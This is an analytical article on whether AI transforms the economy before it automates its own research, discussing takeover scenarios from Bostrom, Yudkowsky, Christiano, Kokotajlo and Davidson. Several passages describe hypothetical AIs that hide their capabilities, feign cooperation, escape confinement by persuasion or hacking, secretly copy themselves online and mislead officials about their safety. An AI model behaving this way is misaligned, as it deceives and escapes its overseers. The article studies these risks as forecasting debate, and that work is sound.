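# Economic deployment of AI before self-improvement in takeover scenarios

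## The question of order and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effective control over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. Researchers have written many scenarios of how one might happen, and they disagree about when, or whether, AI would begin to improve itself. Some expect firms to fill many ordinary jobs with AI for years before then. Others expect an AI company to automate its own research first, and to end up with a system far beyond human ability while most offices and factories look much as they did before. A few think AI could take control without ever improving itself.

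The order matters partly because it affects how much people could learn. Ten years of AI in ordinary jobs would give engineers, courts and insurers a long run of failures to study, in systems still too weak to cause a catastrophe. A system that went from modest to superhuman ability in a few months would give them very little to study. The order also affects how much a hostile AI would have to take over. If AI already runs the payments, the warehouses and some of the weapons, people have given up a good deal of control before any conflict starts. Otherwise, the AI has to seize those systems or build its own.

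### Good's argument and Bostrom's four phases

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's argument does not consider the economy, and it applies equally whether or not less capable machines had already been put to commercial use.

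Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a four-phase takeover scenario around the same loop in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the first phase, pre-criticality, researchers create a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, though human programmers still do most of the work. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Each improvement then makes the AI better at improving itself, so its capability rises rapidly and it acquires whatever other skills it lacks.

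In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to release it or hacks its way out. In the last phase, overt implementation, it no longer needs secrecy. It might strike at humanity directly with a weapon it has already spread around the world, or it might cover the planet with construction projects and destroy the human habitat as a side effect.

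Economic deployment plays a very small part in this scenario. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", abilities in which an AI might far exceed the rest of civilization, and economic productivity is one of them. The AI would use it to earn money for influence, services and hardware. In the book's diagram of the four phases, economic productivity appears in parentheses. The AI may do some trading online during covert preparation, but it does so on its own behalf and after the self-improvement. No industry needs to have adopted AI beforehand. In one illustration, which Bostrom takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI emails DNA sequences to a mail-order laboratory and finds one person willing to mix the vials that come back.

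Bostrom considered whether a heavily networked world, with cloud computing, drones, automated laboratories and electronic payments, would make takeover easier. He doubted that any of these would make much difference, since one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough. He also doubted that engineers could learn whether AI is safe in the usual way, by trying it on a small scale and rolling it out gradually, ready to stop if something goes wrong. A system that can plan strategically has a reason to behave well while it is weak, so its good record is poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong.

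If Bostrom is right on both counts, the order of events matters much less than it first seems. But both claims concern an AI already far more capable than everyone around it. An AI only somewhat better than its rivals would have much more use for money, machinery and allies, and systems too weak to plan a deception would leave an informative track record. It is also uncertain how much power intelligence gives. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power.

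### Hanson's economy of many developers

The economist Robin Hanson argued against this kind of scenario in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. In a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky gives the timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

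Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money to develop a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade anyone to invest. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

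Hanson expected the same of AI. Suppose AI gets better mostly by accumulating "content", meaning knowledge and small modular skills, and many developers with real customers share standards and build on each other's content. Then the AI sector as a whole might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead of the others. His *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) had already included the "local singularity" among futurist visions that underrate how much everyone depends on the worldwide division of labor.

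A lone project could win only if a great many deep insights into "architecture", the overall design of a mind, came quickly. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply that power about a million times, and Hanson thought even that was far from enough. He had looked for such a series of insights in AI research and found mostly variations on a few old ideas.

Hanson still thought history gave reason to watch for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than before. He rejected only the idea of one project bringing this about alone.

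Yudkowsky replied that AI designs differ too much for one system to use what another has learned, so the trade in content would never start. He also argued that even if no AI outruns the other AIs, all of them together could outrun humans and then agree to cut humans out. Hanson thought this unlikely, because AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and exterminating people would endanger those institutions. So even if the case for widely spread gains is sound, it only rules out takeover by a single system that surprises everyone. Whether humans would keep control of an economy full of AI is a separate question, which the two men did not settle.

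### Deployment, diffusion and takeoff

*External deployment* is the use of an AI system by customers and firms outside the company that built it. *Internal deployment* is its use inside that company, including for AI research. A company can do either without the other. For instance, it can use its best model for its own research for months before selling it to anyone.

*Diffusion* is the spread of an existing capability into use across firms and households. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute some of the disagreement among forecasters to people having different ones of these in mind. They also treat how fast AI's capabilities grow and how fast AI transforms society as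 separate disputes.

A *deployment period* is a time when firms put increasingly capable AI into ordinary economic roles, before AI research sustains its own acceleration. The *self-improvement phase* is the period when AI systems do enough of the research on AI to speed it up substantially. Authors differ on how much is enough.

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of modest influence to AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff the least likely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead measures speed by how quickly world output (the total value of goods and services produced in a year) doubles. Two people can therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether to call them slow.

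Takeoff and takeover could each happen without the other, though the two are easily confused. *Takeover* here means takeover by AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, treats the seizure of power by people who control a superintelligence as a different danger.

### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some definitions cover almost any technology in history, while others cover only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. They replace the phrase with separate terms, three of which matter for the order of events.

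*R&D automatability* means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might reach that point and still employ human researchers because diffusion is slow or regulators require it.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems alone can make AI progress speed up, even when outside inputs such as human labor and computing power for training stop growing. The test is to hold those inputs fixed and see whether the rate of growth rises as the technology improves.

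Cunningham and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* in the strict sense of AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A real system can't reach infinity, but it could follow such a curve until some resource ran out.

Some arithmetic helps distinguish automated research, self-sustaining acceleration and an explosion. Suppose an AI company leaves all its research to AI and never adds another chip. If capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every 12 months, AI is doing all the research but progress isn't accelerating, because the growth rate is constant. If the first doubling instead takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the nth 12/n, progress accelerates without an explosion. The sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + … has no upper limit, so capability is still finite on any given date. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … is 24, so infinitely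 many doublings fit inside two years, which is an explosion in the mathematical sense.

Good held that once a machine can do the research, an explosion follows. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may not. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may stall for lack of an input that AI cannot supply, such as chips for experiments. Acceleration can also fade after it begins. An AI company could therefore hand over most of its research to AI and see no runaway growth for years, while other firms kept adopting its products. The deployment period would then still be under way.

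They also distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce value across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so. An AI company would then be improving its algorithms very quickly, but people outside it might notice very little.

### Four possible orders

The scenarios and models that follow each argue for one of these orders:

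1. Deployment comes first. Firms spend years putting AI into ordinary jobs, and the self-improvement phase begins in an economy that already depends on AI.
2. Self-improvement comes first. It starts inside an AI company, through internal deployment, while the wider economy has barely changed. Bostrom's scenario has this order.
3. Both happen at once. AI research is one job among many, and AI takes it over at about the same time as the rest. Hanson's community of developers, who improve AI as they sell it, comes closest to this.
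4. Takeover happens with no self-improvement phase. AI systems that people have built and deployed by ordinary means gain control, either because they seize it or because people hand it over bit by bit.

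## Christiano and Yudkowsky on the years before superintelligence

Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side of the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which reused some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, as Scott Alexander (2022) recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could become far more capable than people, and soon by historical standards, but they disagreed about the years just before that. Yudkowsky pictured a world much like today's in which one project suddenly has overwhelmingly powerful AI, while Christiano pictured a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

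Christiano argued that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that would still bring almost as much economic growth and military strength. He reasoned that because developers are trying to make AI useful and investors can see the profits, somebody will build the worse version and put it to work as soon as it becomes possible. He therefore expected very powerful AI to transform the economy years before incredibly powerful AI exists. He made the same point about funding. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made a fortune in the meantime.

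Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year doubling (41% a year).

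The four years have to end before the one-year doubling starts, so growth during that final year doesn't count towards the four-year doubling. Suppose output grows by 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% in successive years and then by 100%. Output has already more than doubled before the last year begins, so Christiano's prediction is correct. If growth is instead 3%, 4%, 11% and 33% before reaching 100%, output has risen by only 58% beforehand and his prediction is wrong, even though people would notice that 33% growth was unusual.

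The test measures only output, not whether people or AI systems were doing the AI research while output doubled, so it only indirectly tests whether deployment comes before self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually while also spreading through other industries. He was unsure of his prediction about output, and Alexander reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

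### Precursors with little impact

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, and he and Christiano then argued about it for two hours in an online chat. Yudkowsky granted the first step almost entirely, agreeing that there is always a precursor of some sort. For example, about an hour before physicists at the University of Chicago got the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, they had a pile that almost could.

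Yudkowsky rejected the next step in the argument, that the slightly worse version would have almost as much effect. He argued that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. No earlier company with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower.

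Christiano answered that such jumps ought to show up on a smaller scale first. If a strange prototype can go straight from doing nothing to ending the world, some AI products should go straight from no revenue to $100 billion a year, and he saw nothing like that. Yudkowsky's best examples from AI were AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook the best human Go players, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano thought AlphaGo's success came from the field moving from single programmers to a large, well-funded laboratory. He expected a graph of playing strength against research spending to look unremarkable, though he admitted he didn't know the details. He guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth fairly little money.

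Bitcoin and Amazon are weak examples for Yudkowsky because most of the gains in both markets go to one winner, so a near-copy earns little even when the technology is spreading steadily. Nuclear weapons are a much better example, and Christiano counted them as the biggest exception to his rule. So the second step describes how most technologies have behaved, but a technology could break the pattern.

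Yudkowsky's favourite exception was the chimpanzee, which he said has at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have and nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano had tried to deal with this case in the essay. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for designing tools, doing science or passing on culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at those things could lie unused for millions of years. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they will make such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, its sales leap, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

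Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence isn't general. Evolution selected human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could also build nuclear plants. The change took few genes. He concluded that a small change to some possible mind design would make it much more general, and that AI researchers might find that change before shallower systems have spread through the economy.

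Christiano has the better argument here. His answer removes the main reason to expect a sudden jump when engineers are aiming for usefulness, though it doesn't rule one out. Human evolution shows that general intelligence is possible and was reached quickly by evolutionary standards, but it doesn't show how many profitable intermediate designs lie along the route engineers will take. Alexander came to think the comparison deserves little weight in either direction.

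### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky's next reply didn't depend on a jump in the technology. He argued that improvements are already blocked in much of the economy. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. Houses are expensive largely because building them is illegal in many places, and AI-built houses will be illegal there too. Flawless machine translation wouldn't open borders to foreign workers. He said the company whose AI ends the world might also be able to make a true self-driving car, but everyone would be dead a few years before regulators would have approved it.

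On this view, making AI slightly smarter hardly changes economic output. Output changes much only when an AI is capable enough to get around the rules, and by then it is dangerous. Yudkowsky therefore expected growth to stay on trend, which he put at 5% a year, until the end. He did not expect a stage in which the human economy grows by 3,000%.

Christiano answered by listing things people could build in much greater numbers, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He agreed that some governments would block all this but thought it improbable that all of them would. Yudkowsky pointed out that developed countries almost unanimously reject open borders. Christiano also thought that AI could become a large part of the economy without many people adopting it. Google alone was about 1% of the American economy, and in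 his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20%.

At the end of the chat, Christiano said his main update had been about this point. He now understood Yudkowsky to believe that someone could come out of nowhere with a world-ending model but not with a hugely profitable one. That makes regulation the strongest of Yudkowsky's objections to the four-year test, since the objection only requires adoption to be slow compared with progress in AI.

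Yudkowsky's objection proves less than he wanted, however, because economic output could stay flat while many people had ample warning. If regulators kept a very capable AI out of hospitals and building sites, the engineers who built it would still know what it could do, and governments and rival companies might too.

Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and later changed their minds. All the progress they had held back would then be available at once. This matters for anyone who hopes to delay self-improvement by rules alone.

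### Thresholds and self-improvement

Yudkowsky argued that some abilities matter only when they are complete. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators expects to be caught, so it does nothing suspicious. An AI that is certain it can hide everything can act, so a slight improvement in the ability completely changes the behaviour. Alexander infers from this that an AI that needed another year to become capable of building a decisive weapon might pretend in the meantime to be less able than it was, which would keep economic growth below what the technology allowed.

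Christiano's general reply was that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the final system. That doesn't fully answer this objection, which concerns what an AI has reason to do as well as what it can do. But the objection assumes an AI that already plans around its operators. Other companies would keep selling systems that scheme less, and those systems' output would still appear in the figures.

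The most important threshold was self-improvement. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy from nuclear physics, in which two almost identical nuclear piles can have wildly different outputs. A chain reaction depends on how many further neutrons each neutron produces on average. At 0.999, one neutron starts a chain that dies out after a total of about a thousand neutrons, while at 1.001 the total has no limit.

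Alexander found the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction hard to apply, since a discovery about AI doesn't decay as a neutron does. Even if some such threshold exists, the comparison leaves out speed. When each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, a reaction needs about 700 generations to double. It is abrupt only because those generations are extremely short, whereas a generation of AI research takes as long as it takes to have an idea, run the experiments and train a new model. Christiano made much the same point when he said that AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, not when it could double its ability in ten seconds. He argued that if some system could improve itself overwhelmingly in a day, another could have done so in a month years earlier, and would have reached that level first.

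Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure "as fast as the humans". He sketched one path that development might take instead. An AI company uses a system internally on a dozen experiments, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The next version works on itself and gets noticeably better at the job. The excited researchers give it ten times the computing power. It becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet. In this scenario, the AI improves itself through internal deployment, and customers play no part.

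Christiano's reply holds up well as an account of AI research, but it helps him less with the economy. He suggested in the chat that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. These intervals add up to 12 months. He meant the numbers only as an illustration, and real bottlenecks would lengthen the schedule. But if the numbers are anywhere near right, the world has about a year left after research speed first doubles, which is too short for the four-year doubling of output that his own test requires. Smooth self-improvement therefore doesn't by itself produce a smooth economic transition. For Christiano to pass his test on a schedule like this, most of the growth would have to come earlier, in something close to a deployment period, while AI was still only a modest help to researchers.

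### Where the money goes

After the chat, Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's picture requires superintelligence to come from the mainstream of an industry that already earns and spends trillions of dollars. Only then would competitors have tried every promising step before anyone could leap ahead. Yudkowsky thought that technology seldom develops this way. The Wright brothers' project was tiny compared with total spending on machines for travel, as was the first atomic pile compared with all military research. He thought a strange prototype could likewise end the world even if most of the investment went to other projects.

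Christiano agreed that the amount of investment mattered. He said a rival would find it hard to pull ahead of an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars, though it could still happen. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, because nobody would have had time to explore the levels of spending in between.

Yudkowsky allowed that a commercial AI boom might come before superintelligence, but he expected everyone to die in that case too. In a 2025 book with Nate Soares, he returned to the scenario of a single decisive new system. Christiano's slower scenario isn't necessarily safe either. In his 2019 failure story, people gradually lose control to AI systems they have already deployed everywhere.

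### Losing control before output grows

Neither man said much in the chat about whether output was the right thing to watch. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that it wasn't. He cared about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps not the same capabilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match.

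He gave several ways in which AI could take control before it automated the world's work. Winning at politics or war might take less skill or less time. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, which is less time than many products take to spread through a market. An AI that replaces millions of workers has to be cheaper than they are, while an AI that runs a political faction from behind the scenes could be worth a million dollars a day. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market. Or a misaligned AI might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more precautions were paranoid, which plenty of respected humans would probably be saying already.

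Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity and didn't grow much faster until about 1850. People elsewhere had lost much of their control over their future well before growth accelerated. He warned against relying on the analogy, which is loose because the Europeans were not a technology that other people had built and were trying to supervise.

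Instead of the output test, he proposed asking which of several conditions hold in the period before the point of no return: there have been smaller failures that people could learn from, the important AI systems are varied rather than copies of one model, the world is alarmed, many groups share the lead, and the strategic situation has already become strange. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff in his sense.

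The two definitions can disagree in either direction. In one of his examples, profitable AI worries everybody for years, but adoption is so slow that growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to do much for the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

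Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return after hearing the argument. According to a note Kokotajlo added later, Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Matthew Barnett argued in the opposite direction in a comment on the essay. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation, and the economic research he quoted suggests that such technologies can lower output at first.

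Kokotajlo thought it reasonably likely that people would lose control before economic growth accelerated, though he admitted that his arguments weren't conclusive. His list of ways this could happen doesn't show how probable they are, but it does show that the four-year test is an unreliable guide to whether people will have useful warning before they lose control. The world could pass the test after people had already lost control, or fail it after years of useful warning.

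### How a gradual takeoff can look abrupt

Output figures have another, purely arithmetical weakness. AI can improve at a steady rate and still add little to total output until shortly before it makes up most of it. Suppose the ordinary economy produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year, while AI adds 0.1 units on top. World output passes Christiano's test if AI's contribution triples every year, but fails it if the contribution grows fivefold every year.

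| Year | World output if AI's part triples yearly | World output if AI's part grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 104 |
| 2 | 107 | 109 |
| 3 | 112 | 122 |
| 4 | 121 | 175 |
| 5 | 140 | 428 |
| 6 | 192 | |
| 7 | 342 | |
| 8 | 783 | |

In the middle column, output first doubles within a year between years 7 and 8, after tripling over the previous four years. In the last column, it more than doubles between years 4 and 5, after rising by only 75% over the previous four years. AI's growth rate is constant in both cases. In the fast case, an observer who watched only world output would see three nearly normal years followed by explosive growth.

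The model assumes that people and AI don't make each other more productive. If they produce more together than apart, the gains arrive earlier and increase more gradually. Christiano still took the problem seriously. He later raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary of that definition.

Price statistics can also obscure how powerful a technology is. Suppose half of what people buy, by value, becomes ten times cheaper to produce and the other half stays the same. A basket of goods that used to cost $100 now costs $55. If the first half had become ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost about $50. Statistics based on such a basket hardly distinguish the two cases, even though the second technology is far more powerful.

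A one-year doubling of world output without an earlier four-year doubling would be historically rare, but it would have some precedent. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for doublings without an earlier one at least a quarter as fast, and found two. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC without having previously doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, probably without having previously doubled within 24,000 years.

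The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern, which supports Christiano's view. But the earlier exception coincides with the start of farming, one of the very few changes in history comparable in scale to what both men expected from AI. The figures for those millennia are also few and based on guesswork, so we can't conclude much from the search.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano complained during the chat that Yudkowsky kept claiming vindication without predicting anything in advance. They had great trouble finding something to bet on, because both expected fairly smooth progress until shortly before the end. In November 2021 they found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold in one of the contests from 2022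 to 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem on the exam at less than 4%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky scored the bet in bits. A forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other gave it. Taking Christiano's probability of a gold medal as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, Yudkowsky would gain one bit if there were a gold. Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if there were not, since his 92% is only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%.

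In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's system scored 35 out of 42 points, according to the company's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an online discussion from that month. Three former medallists graded its answers. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) reports that Google had entered officially and that the Olympiad certified its result. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the prediction market about the bet then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule.

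So Yudkowsky won a bet on an event he had called unlikely. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold would move his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than steady growth in model size. But in the same post he explained why the bet was weak evidence on their deeper dispute. Theorem proving had little investment or economic importance, so even a sudden leap there would not contradict his claim that progress is gradual in crowded, profitable fields. The field also had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

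The 2025 problems weaken the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the six were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Existing models could already solve problems as difficult as those five. Epoch AI saw the main advance in reliability, because each system had a single submission and made no logical slip in five proofs. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck. On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he estimated that in 10 to 20% of years an AI could get gold by solving only the kinds of problems he expected AI to manage.

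The bet provides almost no evidence about whether firms will reorganise themselves around AI before AI speeds up its own development. A gold medal shows only that AI reached a certain level in mathematics by a certain date. OpenAI's announcement is slightly more relevant. OpenAI described its winner as an experimental general-purpose model and planned to release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Its internal systems were therefore months ahead of its products, but it meant to sell the capability eventually.

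### World output in 2026

World output is growing at roughly 3% a year in 2026, far below the 19% needed to double in four years or even the 9% needed to double in eight. Yudkowsky predicted this, but so did anyone who thought the transition hadn't begun. Christiano's claim is about the years just before output doubles in a single year, and nobody knows when or whether that will happen. The two forecasts differ only close to that point, which is why Christiano and Yudkowsky found it so hard to agree on a bet.

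In the 2021 chat, Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that this was possible under his own model but would look much more like Christiano's future than his, provided the cause was clearly AI and not a rebound from a pandemic. Christiano later suggested betting on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, which he thought had a more than 25% chance of happening. Yudkowsky could win only if there were clear signs that the world was about to end before those four years of growth had occurred, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano noted that he would then be paying Yudkowsky just before the world ended.

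The 3% figure makes it harder to believe both that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and that output will pass the test first. Suppose output starts doubling every year from the beginning of 2030. To pass the test on the four years from 2026 to 2029, output has to double over that time. If it grows by 3% in both 2026 and 2027, it must then grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029. The sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time weaker AI has to spread through the economy, and the more likely Yudkowsky is to be right about output, even if Christiano is right about the technology. Christiano accepted a version of this in 2021, when he said that his prediction would have been wrong if AI had utterly transformed the world by 2025. The 3% figure is not a problem for someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s.

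## Davidson's model: AI research is automated before the economy

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy about the years before superintelligence. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how long that period would last. He agreed with Christiano that AI would probably improve without a sudden jump, but found that steady improvement could still take AI from useful to superhuman within a few years. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, because the slope is continuous but still terrifying.

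### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. Each task is weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Because the measure counts tasks rather than jobs, AI could reach the 20% level without being able to do any whole job.

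"Readily" means firms would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies needed. Davidson chose 20% because one success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the world. He put world output at about $100 trillion a year, half of which paid for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

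This interval is the closest the model comes to a deployment period. The match is rough because firms can deploy AI before the 20% mark, and AI speeds up research well before the 100% mark. Davidson thinks that by the end of the interval, AI could very likely permanently take control from humanity if that were its goal.

### The gap

The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations for all tasks and 10³² for 20% of them. The difference is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

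Evidence from human brains suggests the gap is small. In the studies Davidson used, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. If that held over a much wider range, a brain ten times larger would mean about 110 more points, enough to separate someone who could do very little paid work from someone who could do nearly all of it. Training an AI model ten times larger takes about 100 times the computing power, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

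AI's abilities are much more uneven than people's, however. A calculator multiplies better than any human but can do almost nothing else. AI might automate 20% of tasks through strengths like this and still be far from automating the rest. In the language model forecasts Davidson looked at, some benchmarks needed about 10,000 times as much training as others, and ordinary work varies more than benchmarks do.

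He also thought jobs might be hard to split. An AI that can write a presentation only from a plan in a particular format saves little time if someone has to prepare the plan. Firms could reorganise around such a tool, but that usually takes decades. If AI has to do nearly all of a job before it is worth using for any of it, the 20% and 100% marks will be close together, leaving firms very little time in which AI does only part of the work. This makes it the most important of the three arguments for the order of events.

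### Investment and AI labour

The speed depends on how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. Effective compute is the money spent on the run multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms.

Davidson assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips would triple every year until it reached a limit, while total spending on chips doubled about every three years. Spending on chip research would grow by 17% a year and spending on AI software research by 25%. He estimated the results of that research from past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced roughly five doublings in operations per dollar. For software, he assumed 1.25 doublings in efficiency per doubling of cumulative research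 spending.

A rough calculation with human effort alone gives progress of about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross. AI labour shortens this. If AI does half of all research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more work on its own half than people did, which in Davidson's best guess could raise output up to eightfold. The resulting improvements in chips and algorithms make it possible to train AI that does more kinds of task, and to run more copies on the tasks it already does. With his best-guess inputs, the full simulation takes 12 years to cross the gap without AI labour and five with it. When he varied the inputs across 10,000 runs, the median was about three years.

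The fuller *Takeoff speeds report* estimates when AI labour overtakes hiring as the main source of growth in research effort. In a version without bottlenecks, this happens once AI does about 25% of the cognitive tasks in software and chip research. Research may have passed that point by the time AI does 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy. If so, the model has almost no period in which AI is a major economic force but only a small help to AI research.

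### Why research comes first

Davidson assumed that tasks in AI software and chip research need somewhat less training than tasks in the wider economy. He was unsure how much less, and he didn't derive the difference from data. One reason for the difference, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, is that coding and AI research take place entirely on computers and have fairly measurable results, which makes it easier to train AI to do them.

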